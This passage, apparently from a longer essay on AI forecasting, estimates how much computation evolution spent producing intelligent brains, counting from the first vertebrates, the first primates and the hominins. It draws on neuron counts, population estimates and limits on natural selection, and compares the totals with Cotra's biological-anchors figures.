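Ray's five million neurons for a small fish seem about right. In *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) counted the brain cells of 11 fish species and found 8.9 million in a zebrafish, including cells other than neurons. Ray also assumes that every fish brain is as densely packed with cells as a zebrafish's, which is less accurate. A trout's brain has about a third as many cells per milligram, so the lower fish figure, which depends on larger fish, could be up to three times too high.

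The upper figure may also be too high, because bristlemouths are unusually small. *Dynamics of daily vertical migration in mesopelagic fish communities* estimates that the Southern Ocean has 18 trillion lanternfish weighing 48.3 million tonnes, or 2.7 grams each, which is eight times the weight of Ray's bristlemouth. In the data of Estienne and colleagues, brain mass grows with about the square root of body mass, so a tonne of lanternfish would have about a third as much brain as a tonne of bristlemouths. The uncertainty about the total mass of fish matters more than any of these corrections.

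### From neuron-years to FLOP

The totals below are a new calculation, because Ray did not convert neuron-years into FLOP and Cotra did not count fish. They combine Ray's neuron-years with the two rates implied by Cotra's figures, about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for a nematode and 10,000 for a human.

| FLOP/s per neuron | Vertebrates, total FLOP | All animals, total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 33 for every animal | 2 × 10^40 to 5 × 10^40 | 10^41 to 7 × 10^41 |
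| 10,000 for every animal | 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^43 to 2 × 10^44 |
| 10,000 for vertebrates, 33 for the rest | 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 | 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |

At the worm's rate, the total for vertebrates is somewhat less than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for all animals, as expected for a subset, but at the human rate it is at least 50 times her figure.

This is possible because vertebrate neurons may have far more synapses than nematode neurons, and because Cotra's estimate compares nematodes with humans but leaves out the animals in between, including fish. A human neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses and a nematode neuron has about 25, while Cotra's rate per synapse is nearly the same for both. If 10^23 fish neurons run at 10,000 FLOP/s each, the fish together perform 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as all the nematodes.

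If fish neurons resemble human ones, the bottom row of the table follows Cotra's own method most closely. In that case fish do over 95% of the computation, and starting the count at the first vertebrates rather than the first neurons makes almost no difference.

But it is not clear that fish neurons resemble human ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates the computing needs of several animals' brains from their neurons and synapses, but leaves out the larval zebrafish because there is no reliable synapse count for it. A rate between 33 and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron seems likely. Using Ray's neuron-years, the vertebrate total exceeds Cotra's 10^41 FLOP if each neuron performs more than about 60 to 210 FLOP/s. At her rate of FLOP/s per synapse, that means 50 to 160 synapses per neuron. That is not many by the standards of a human brain, so fish probably belong in the total,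 although nobody has shown this by counting their synapses.

One could also estimate compute by the neuron instead of by the synapse. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain but mentions a simpler rule of one FLOP every time a neuron could fire. Under that rule, a worm's neuron needs about as much compute as a fish's if both can fire equally often, so starting with the vertebrates cuts both total compute and neuron-years about tenfold.

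### What the first vertebrates already had

Starting the count at the first vertebrates assumes that neurons and simple nerve nets evolve easily, and that the hard part was evolving a centralized brain that could learn flexibly. Whether this is the right starting point depends partly on what the first vertebrate brains could do.

Most of the evidence comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose line split from ours early in vertebrate history. If lampreys and mammals share a feature, their common ancestor probably had it. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, date the split to about 560 million years ago and find the basic organization of the two brains remarkably similar. In both, the roof of the midbrain contains a map of the animal's surroundings. Lampreys can also sense electric fields, and their electrical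 map lines up with the visual one, so signals from the same spot reinforce each other and conflicting signals suppress each other. Some neurons in the midbrain roof turn the animal toward a target, and others turn it away from looming objects.

The lamprey's forebrain is just as similar to a mammal's. Its thalamus relays sight and touch to the pallium, the region that corresponds to our cortex, and the pallium has its own maps of the visual field and the body. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions, have the same layout as in mammals, as does the system of dopamine neurons that feeds into them and responds to striking events. According to *Circuits Regulating Pleasure and Happiness*, lampreys also have a dedicated structure for choosing whether to continue a rewarding behavior or abandon an unrewarding one. The difference is size, as nearly every part of a mammal's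 brain has many more neurons.

Lampreys also lack a few kinds of brain cell. Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, recorded which genes are active in some 159,000 lamprey brain cells and compared the adult cells with those of a mouse. The broad families of cells matched, but the lampreys had no cell types typical of the cerebellum and no cells that wrap the brain's nerve fibers in myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. The ancestral vertebrate probably lacked both.

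Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, argues that one new ability, model-free reinforcement learning, explains most of what early vertebrates added. An animal that learns this way finds out by trial and error which actions lead to reward in which situations, without imagining the consequences beforehand. On this account, the basal ganglia learn to predict rewards and cancel the dopamine response to expected ones, so dopamine signals the difference between predicted and received reward. Bennett holds that planning, in which an animal imagines possible actions before choosing one, began only with the first mammals.

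The lamprey atlas doesn't entirely fit this account. Bennett lists the cerebellum among the new structures of the early vertebrates and gives it a role in timing, but Lamanna and colleagues find no proper cerebellum in the lamprey. There is much stronger evidence that early vertebrates had the basal ganglia and dopamine system, which the theory mainly relies on.

A companion paper, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, attributes three more specific abilities to early vertebrates:

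- Navigating by a map. Fish can find new routes to a familiar place from many starting points. An ant that has learned one path out to food and another path home gets lost if someone puts it on the outbound path on its way home, when it only needed to turn around.
- Timing. Goldfish and zebrafish learn how long after a warning a shock will come, and speed up just before it. Honeybees couldn't tell intervals of 15 seconds from intervals of two minutes.
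- Learning from something that fails to happen. Fish will repeat an action that prevents an expected shock even if the warning light stays on. Crabs, ants and honeybees learn only if the action also turns off the light.

The comparison with invertebrates is disputed. Some experimenters have reported map-like memory in insects and timing in bees, but critics question the interpretation or the methods. The fish evidence is also limited, because goldfish and zebrafish have jaws, so what they share with mammals can be traced only to the first jawed vertebrates. Extending it to the first vertebrates relies on the resemblance between lamprey brains and ours, not on behavioral experiments with lampreys.

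Learning itself is older than the first vertebrates. Flatworms, mollusks and nematodes can all learn to associate one event with another, and the paper traces this ability to the first bilaterians. Bennett also says those animals had the first brains, meaning centers where signals from different senses compete to determine which way the animal turns. So the first vertebrates had a better brain, but earlier animals already had brains and could learn.

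Starting with the vertebrates is a problem for anyone who thinks the vertebrate brain was the hard part. Lampreys and mammals inherited its basic plan from a common ancestor, so that plan existed by the time their lines split. The search that produced it took place mostly among earlier animals without backbones, which a vertebrate count omits. The count does include everything that came afterward, such as the cerebellum, myelin, planning and the enormous growth in the number of neurons.

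Counting from the first vertebrates leaves out the 80 million years between the first neurons and the oldest vertebrate fossils. Cotra's nematodes would perform about 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP in that time. That is about as much as all the vertebrates since then if vertebrate neurons run at the nematode rate, and about half a percent or less of the vertebrate total if they run at the human rate.

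## Counting from the first primates

No published estimate in FLOP seems to start with the first primates, about 66 million years ago. This start doesn't appear in any of the criticisms of Cotra's estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt collected. But biologists have published enough about primate populations and brains to make such an estimate, which comes to roughly 2 × 10^37 FLOP, a few thousand times less than Cotra's total.

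The closest published calculation measures energy. The roboticist Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, divides the human line into seven stages, from single cells to hominins. For each stage he multiplies the energy an animal uses before it reproduces by the number of generations and the number of animals in a generation. The primate stage covers the 20 million years before the hominins:

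7.3 × 10^9 joules × 4 × 10^6 generations × 1,000 animals = 2.9 × 10^19 joules

That is 29 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Winfield's table gives 292, and the other six stages are also ten times too high, so his total for evolving humans should be about 800 exajoules instead of 8,000.

This is a lineage count, which is why it has only 1,000 primates. Winfield says the population sizes are little more than guesses. He treats the result as a lower bound because it leaves out the plants and insects that our ancestors depended on. A thousand brains at 10^13 FLOP/s each, about right for a small monkey, would perform only 2 × 10^31 FLOP in 66 million years. The estimate below covers all primates.

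### How many primates, and how big were their brains?

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) used population reports for 392 species of land mammal to train a model that estimates the other 4,413, and arrived at a total of 22 million tonnes. According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals on Earth* (2025), primates make up 4% of that total. This is about 900,000 tonnes, so if the average primate weighs between 1 and 10 kilograms, there are between 10^8 and 10^9 of them.

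There can't be many more than that today. According to a forum post about the study, its data include 55.8 billion bats and 25.9 billion rodents. Bats and rodents make up over 90% of all wild land mammals, so all other groups combined, including shrews, rabbits and deer, have at most nine billion animals.

Past primate numbers are harder to estimate. Sub-Saharan Africa has lost up to half of its primates since pre-industrial times, according to Aberystwyth University's *Sub-Saharan Africa has lost up to half of its primates* (2025). *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the total weight of wild mammals 50,000 years ago was about ten times what it is today. Most of the difference was in animals heavier than 44 kilograms. Few primates are that heavy, so the factor of ten probably doesn't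 apply to them.

Field surveys give higher numbers. Fashing and Cords (2000), in *Diurnal Primate Densities and Biomass in the Kakamega Forest*, list ten African rainforests with between 319 and 2,898 kilograms of primates per square kilometer. The median is about 860. Africa has around two million square kilometers of rainforest, which at that density would hold 1.7 million tonnes of primates, nearly twice the estimate for the whole world. But researchers tend to study monkeys where they are plentiful, and two of the three richest sites are small patches of forest into which the animals may have crowded. Critics of Greenspoon's group also worked from local densities, and their method gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of mammal. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, rejected the critics' population sizes as unreasonably high.

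SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* reports that a human has 134 times as many neurons as a marmoset, a small South American monkey. A human has 86 billion neurons, so a marmoset has about 640 million. A macaque has ten times as many as a marmoset. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate implied by Carlsmith's figure for the human brain, a marmoset's brain runs at 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a macaque's at 6 × 10^13.

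| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds elapsed | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Primates alive at one time | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| FLOP/s per brain | 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Total FLOP | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^39 |

The outer columns are too extreme. Ten billion primates would have to be very small ones, like the first primates, which were smaller than rats, and animals that size don't have a macaque's brain. It is better to work from body weight. A marmoset weighs about a third of a kilogram and a macaque about six, so they have roughly two billion and one billion neurons per kilogram. These are close enough that the size of the typical primate hardly matters:

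9 × 10^8 kg × (1 to 2) × 10^9 neurons per kg × 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron × 2.1 × 10^15 seconds = 2 × 10^37 to 4 × 10^37 FLOP

The largest uncertainty is the FLOP/s per neuron. Within Carlsmith's range, it could be a hundred times lower or higher, which would change the total by the same factor. The second largest is the combined weight of all living primates, averaged over 66 million years. This could plausibly be ten times less than today's if early primates were rare, or ten times more if they filled the much larger forests of warmer periods. At the same rate per neuron, vertebrates as a whole performed more than 100,000 times as much computation as primates, and the main uncertainty in that ratio is the size of the populations.

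Everyone who has ever lived adds only about 10^35 FLOP to the total, less than 1%. People now have several hundred times as many neurons as all other primates combined, but they have been numerous for only a short time.

### The case for starting here

The main scientific reason for starting with primates is the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that, as primate brains get bigger, they gain neurons more efficiently than most other mammals' brains do. In the early 2000s, biologists counted neurons by examining thin slices of brain tissue under a microscope. Herculano-Houzel, then a new assistant professor in Rio de Janeiro, decided to dissolve the brain instead, because the slicing method was slow and the branches of neighboring cells were hard to tell apart.

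Herculano-Houzel hardened the tissue in formaldehyde and then mashed it with detergent in a glass tube, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei, the small spheres that hold their DNA, intact. Every neuron has one nucleus, so the number of neuron nuclei is the number of neurons. One dye makes all the nuclei visible, and a second sticks to a protein found only in neurons. She counted a few hundred nuclei in a drop of the liquid and scaled up to the whole tube, which gave 200 million neurons for a rat. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* notes that the method takes less time than counting cells in slices and gives similar results.

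She reviewed the results for more than 30 species in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Among rodents, brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.5, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. Among primates the exponent is about 1, so the same increase in neurons makes the brain only 10 or 11 times heavier. Rodent neurons are larger and sparser in larger brains, while primate neurons stay about the same size.

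A capybara, the largest rodent, and a rhesus macaque both have brains of 70 to 80 grams. The capybara has 22 times as many neurons as a mouse, which has about 70 million:

- Capybara: 22 × 7 × 10^7 = 1.5 × 10^9 neurons
- Macaque: 10 × 6.4 × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^9 neurons

A macaque brain has about four times as many neurons as a capybara brain of the same mass, and the primate advantage grows with brain size. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would be 20 times as heavy as the capybara's and have 20^(2/3), or about 7.4, times as many neurons. That is 11 billion, close to Herculano-Houzel's figure of 12 billion. A human brain of that weight has 86 billion, and a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many.

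The reason seems to be wiring. Signals have farther to travel in a bigger brain, and bigger rodent brains have longer and thicker fibers to carry them. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many neurons in its cortex as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue that contains the long fibers. A capuchin monkey has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas, who worked with Herculano-Houzel, thinks that about 1% of primate neurons handle long-distance communication and most other connections are local.

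The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack their neurons more densely, but told SAPIENS that he wanted more data before believing that the trend line differs. Herculano-Houzel had studied about a dozen of several hundred primate species. For the cortex, *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains* gives an exponent of 1.65 for rodents (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 1.76) and 0.97 for primates (0.78 to 1.16). The intervals are far apart, which is good evidence against Barton's doubt, but related species aren't fully independent data points, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

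### Was the rest only enlargement?

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is "a scaled-up primate brain". It has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. As in most mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, and each neuron uses about as much energy as a mouse's. A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons and a gorilla 33 billion, so on this view their brains differ from ours mainly in size.

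If so, the important discovery was the way primates pack and connect their neurons, and after that their brains mostly just got bigger. The first primates are then an awkward starting point, because counting from them leaves out the search that produced this change. SAPIENS dates the change to a little over 60 million years ago and describes the earliest primates as already having it. The date is inferred from living species. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that hoofed mammals and afrotherians (elephants and their relatives) share the scaling rules of rodents, even though primates are more closely related to rodents than either group is. The simplest explanation is that early mammals had those rules and the primate line departed from them.

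Enlarging the brain shouldn't take much search, because a design that works at several sizes needs few new ideas to work at a larger one. Most of the 10^37 FLOP would then have gone into primates' everyday lives rather than into finding anything an engineer would need. Counting from the first primates makes more sense for someone who takes the primate brain as given and thinks a later step, such as language, was the improbable one.

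The enlargement view assumes that intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2014 the anthropologist Evan MacLean and his colleagues tested 36 species on self-control, for example by seeing whether an animal would reach around a transparent barrier to get food or bump into it. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, while brain size relative to body size predicted them poorly. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons in the cortex predicted the scores about as well as absolute brain volume did. Comparing primates with one another can't settle whether volume or neuron number matters, because the two rise together in primates.

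Birds and whales make a better test because their neuron counts do not track brain size. A Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut but has nearly 530 million neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, and jays outperform some primates whose brains are five times larger. This supports counting neurons, but it also means that dense packing is not special to primates, since birds evolved it separately. Whales have large brains with relatively few neurons. A 2025 study, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found 3.2 billion neurons in a cortex with twice the mass of ours, which has 16 billion. An earlier count from slices had put the minke whale at 12.8 billion. The new study argues that the earlier method overcounted, but a fourfold disagreement about one species calls for caution, because at 12.8 billion the whale would nearly match us.

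Humans don't have the most neurons of any animal when the whole brain is counted. Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter predicted that they would, but her group later found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, so the claim that humans have the most now depends on the cortex alone.

The primate advantage is also hard to express in FLOP. Carlsmith's figure depends on the number of synapses, and the few measurements that Herculano-Houzel cites suggest that a cubic millimeter of brain contains about the same number of synapses in every species. The capybara and the macaque would then have the same number of synapses, and at the same firing rates their brains would perform the same FLOP/s, even though the macaque has four times as many neurons. Either FLOP are a poor measure of what made primates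 different, or packing neurons closely matters less than Herculano-Houzel thinks.

The method used to count neurons destroys every connection in the brain and sorts cells into only two kinds, neurons and everything else. A human brain could therefore have an ordinary number of neurons and still have unusual wiring or cell types. Some evidence suggests that wiring matters. Whatever the size of their brains, rodents have about 40 cortical areas, which are patches of cortex that each handle a particular task. Galagos have around 100, marmosets 170, macaques 270 and humans 360. Kaas thinks that some of the newer areas took on tasks such as recognizing faces and processing language. Genes also differ. In mice given SRGAP2C, a gene found only in the human line, neurons in the cortex formed more synapses and took longer to mature. Genetic changes like this one happened within the last few million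 years. Counting from the first primates includes them, along with some 60 million years of evolution that we share with other apes and monkeys.

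## Counting from the growth of the hominin brain

Counting from the hominins covers only the last stage of the search, from an ape's brain to a human one. It comes to about 10^34 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the primate total. The count can start either at the split from the chimpanzee line or about 2.5 million years ago, when hominin brains began to grow quickly. Both totals are new calculations from published dates, brain volumes and population sizes.

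Since the split:

2 × 10^14 seconds × 10^5 individuals × 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^34 FLOP

Since the brain began to grow quickly:

8 × 10^13 seconds × 10^5 individuals × 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 6 × 10^33 FLOP

The first span is about 6.3 million years. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The brain speeds are scaled down by volume from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a modern human, assuming that hominin brains had as many synapses per cubic millimeter as ours. Early hominins had brains about a third the size of ours, so the average speed over the whole period is roughly half the modern figure. Starting at the later date leaves out 60% of the time but only 40% of the computation, because the brains were still small.

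The size of the population matters much more than the choice between the two dates:

| Individuals alive at one time | Since the split, total FLOP | Since 2.5 million years ago, total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10^34 | 6 × 10^33 |
| 10^6 | 10^35 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 10^7 | 10^36 | 6 × 10^35 |

The bottom row uses Shulman and Bostrom's upper bound on the human population before farming, and even that gives only a twentieth of the primate total.

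The count has to stop before farming began. Most people who have ever lived were born with brains that evolution had already produced, so their lives weren't part of the search for those brains. Including everyone who has ever lived would add ten times the total in the top row.

### How many hominins were there?

Hominin fossils are too rare to show how large the population was, so estimates come from DNA. Two copies of a gene usually have an older common ancestor in a large population than in a small one, so they have had more time to diverge. Geneticists use this relationship to estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would show the same genetic variation as the real one.

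*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) estimates past effective population size from the ages of genes' common ancestors. If the effective size had always been 10^4, a sample of 60 copies of a gene would have a 98% chance of sharing an ancestor within the last two million years. At 10^5, the chance would be only 0.4%. In the study, 19% of the genes had common ancestors older than two million years. The best fit was an effective size of 10^5 until about 980,000 years ago and 10^4 after that.

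Other estimates fall in or near this range. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees numbered 198,000. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* gives a figure of up to about 30,000 for around 200,000 years ago.

The FLOP formula requires the number of living individuals, which is usually larger than the effective population size. This is because the number of living individuals includes children and people who never reproduce, and because a population that occasionally shrinks has a low effective size even if it is large most of the time. The geneticist Aaron Ragsdale makes the general point in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*. *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers* adds that effective size also depends on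 how densely people live and how far they go to find a mate.

Effective size can also overestimate the number of ancestors. If they lived in separate groups that rarely mixed, their genes would look as varied as those of a larger population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* finds that a history in which two lineages separated and later mixed fits modern human DNA better than a single mixing population does. The early effective size of 10^5 could therefore be partly due to this separation rather than to a large population.

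If there were three to ten living hominins for each one in the effective population, there were 300,000 to a million in the early period and 30,000 to 100,000 in the later one. On that assumption, the top row of the table is somewhat low for most of the span, and the middle row is about the highest the genetic evidence supports. These counts include only populations that left living descendants, because they are estimated from modern DNA. Counting all hominins would add the large-jawed *Paranthropus*, most Neanderthals and many populations of *Homo erectus*, which might justify 10^6.

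### The disputed population crash

*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) analyzed the DNA of 3,154 living people and argued that the ancestral population nearly died out, with only about 1,280 breeding individuals alive between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Popular Science's *An ‘ancestral bottleneck’ took out nearly 99 percent of the human population* puts the loss at 98.7%, which implies about 100,000 breeding individuals beforehand.

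The team's program, FitCoal, uses a summary of the DNA called the site frequency spectrum, which records how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Very different population histories can produce nearly the same spectrum. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) used another program, mushi, to construct a history that has only a mild decline but nearly the same spectrum as the crash. They simulated DNA under this history, and two other methods roughly recovered the history from that DNA. FitCoal, given the history's expected spectrum, inferred a severe crash that was not in the history.

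They also pointed out that the 2023 study found the crash in African populations but not in others. These populations separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have left genetic traces in both. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it.

The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal matched the average in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. When the data were simulated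 with a population crash, FitCoal recovered the crash but mushi could not. The team no longer finds a significant difference between African and other populations.

This weakens the test by Deng and colleagues, who used mushi to build their history. But a program that detects real crashes may still report false ones, and other methods have failed to find this crash. The fossils are ambiguous too. The original team cites a gap in the African record, but Chris Stringer, quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, would expect a severe global change in climate to have left gaps elsewhere.

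The dispute barely changes the total. Even if nobody had been alive for those 117,000 years, the count since the split would drop by less than 3%. A crash would matter more for how the search worked, because in a tiny population a genetic change can spread by luck even if it brings no advantage. Zhou and colleagues link the crash to a later rise in brain size.

### Did the brain grow steadily or in jumps?

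The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 milliliters, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 in the late Paleolithic, according to the 2023 review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. In the 193 fossils that *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examined, volumes increased very slowly until about two million years ago and stayed below or just above 500 milliliters, only slightly more than in living great apes. They then rose quickly in *Homo*, while *Paranthropus* kept small brains until at least 1.4 million years ago.

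Even in *Homo*, brain growth was not universal. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists two late exceptions. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall that lived on an Indonesian island until around 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 milliliters. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 milliliters.

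Researchers disagree about whether the growth was gradual. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago. The 2023 review also describes long periods of little change and questions whether the growth was as smooth as it would be if it had happened within species.

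Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using brain volumes from 285 skulls and adjusting for body size, they separated the trend over time within each species from the differences between earlier and later species. Because the age, body weight and species of many fossils are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different possible family tree.

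Relative brain size rose over time within species, and the trend was steeper in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis*, our own species and above all the Neanderthals. After accounting for this, there was no separate trend between species, and the number of times a line had split into new species did not predict its brain size. This counts against the older idea that brains jumped in size when a new species appeared and then stayed the same.

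The two results conflict less than they seem. Gingerich tracked absolute volume in one broad lineage, whereas Püschel and colleagues tracked volume relative to body size and let each species have its own slope. If a lineage's early species had shallow slopes and its later ones had steep slopes, the pooled skulls could show both standstills and bursts. But the slopes depend on which skulls belong to which species, and specialists often disagree about that.

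Gingerich's rates also show that the growth required little selection. The typical change from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as biologists measure in living animals. If a standard deviation is about 10% of brain volume, tripling the volume takes an increase of about 12 standard deviations. If every change were upward, that would take 80 generations, or 2,000 years. The hominins took about two million years, a thousand times longer, so most of the changes must have canceled out. Selection for a bigger brain could not have sustained the faster pace for long without new mutations, but the gap is so large that the speed of selection probably didn't limit the brain's growth. The energy a large brain needs is a more likely limit.

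Brain volume is an imperfect record of intelligence, as *Homo floresiensis* shows. In *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) used brain volume to estimate the general cognitive ability of 68 extinct primate species. They found that it changed in bursts, with the largest rise after our line split from the gorillas' about ten million years ago. Because the estimates depend on brain volume, they aren't independent evidence of when intelligence increased. A change in the brain's wiring could have made hominins much more capable without leaving any trace in their skulls.

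### How many changes could selection try?

The search can also be measured by genetic change. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations. If each generation had 10^5 individuals, about 2 × 10^10 hominins lived in that time. The low end of Baum's estimate for all life on Earth is 10^30 creatures.

That was still enough for selection to try every simple change to the genome. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* uses a mutation rate of 2.5 × 10^-8 per position per generation. Each person has two copies of the genome, which gives

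2.4 × 10^10 individuals × 2 copies × 2.5 × 10^-8 = 1,200 mutations at each position

A DNA letter can change into any of three others, so each possible one-letter change occurred about 400 times. More recent measurements put the mutation rate at about half the value used here, which lowers the count to about 200. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of avoiding early extinction, but if it arises 200 times, it should survive about four times.

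Combinations of mutations are far less likely. At the higher mutation rate, the chance that any of these hominins was born with two particular one-letter changes, both new, is about 1 in 150,000. The two changes don't have to arise together if the first is useful, or at least harmless, and spreads before the second happens. An improbable event in this period would therefore have to be a combination whose parts were useless or harmful separately, or an unusual rearrangement of the DNA.

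### How much information can selection add?

Selection can also be measured in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection provides at most three bits per generation. By the same reasoning, it provides at most one bit per generation in apes that have four offspring per couple.

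The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early calculation of this kind in 1961. If a gene variant starts at a share *p* of the population and spreads to everyone, the information gained is log2(1/*p*) bits. A new mutation among 10^5 individuals starts as one copy in 200,000:

log2(200,000) = 17.6 bits

The formula gives the number of times the variant's share must double to reach the whole population. If selection removes half of each generation and never removes a carrier, the share doubles every generation, so this takes 17.6 generations. Weaker selection takes longer but requires the same number of deaths overall, as J. B. S. Haldane showed. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with noticing that Haldane's "cost of natural selection" and the information gained are the same quantity.

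*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that Kimura's measure has no upper limit, because a variant that starts out rare enough can gain any number of bits by spreading. Yet a DNA letter has only four possible values, so it can't store more than two bits. Kimura's figure is better read as a measure of how much selection a change took than of how much information the genome ends up with.

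Later writers disagree about how fast the stored information can grow. In the 1990s Robert Worden derived a limit that depends on how strongly selection acts on a trait and estimated it at a small fraction of a bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay found that a population can gain up to about one bit per generation without sexual reproduction, and on the order of the square root of *G* bits with it, where *G* is the size of the genome.

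Sex makes such a difference in MacKay's model because it reshuffles the parents' genes. Some children get many more of the good variants than others, so each death can remove many bad variants at once. Without sex, selection soon uses up the differences between individuals, and further change depends on new mutations. Worden believed that his limit also held for sexual reproduction, but MacKay's result contradicts this.

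Over the 240,000 generations since the split, the limits allow:

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, taking a tenth of a bit as the "small fraction" | 0.1 | 24,000 |
| MacKay, without sex | 1 | 240,000 |
| MacKay, with sex and 10^8 positions that matter | 10^4 | 2.4 × 10^9 |

The last figure exceeds what 10^8 positions can store, so the number of generations isn't a serious constraint in MacKay's model with sex. That model assumes every position contributes to fitness independently. Real genes interact, and selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations from genes that already work, so the actual gain was probably much smaller.

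The middle row amounts to 30 kilobytes, the size of about 5,000 words of plain text. At two bits per letter, selection could have determined 120,000 letters. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage, so selection at this rate could account for less than 1% of the human changes. Selection could have spread fewer than 14,000 new mutations on Kimura's accounting, which requires 17.6 bits per change. The rest of the human changes must have spread by chance or alongside useful mutations nearby.

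Counting letters also understates the difference between the genomes. Yoo and colleagues compared ape genomes and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of a genome did not line up one-to-one with another species' genome. Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive and probably has little to do with the brain, but some of it contains duplicated genes. Each ape species differs from humans by slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost.

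Dividing the hominin total by 240,000 bits gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP per bit. That is about two thousand times the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

### Which genes enlarged the cortex?

Only a few of the genetic changes have a known connection to brain growth. *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) describes the changes that made the larger cortex possible as still poorly understood. The best-studied candidates are duplicated genes that affect how long cells in the fetal brain keep dividing before they become neurons. A few more rounds of division can produce many more neurons, so a small genetic change can have a large effect.

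The gene *ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of another gene, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*, a 2024 review, describes experiments in which researchers added this gene to mice and marmosets. Both animals normally have a smooth cortex, but with the gene it developed folds before birth.

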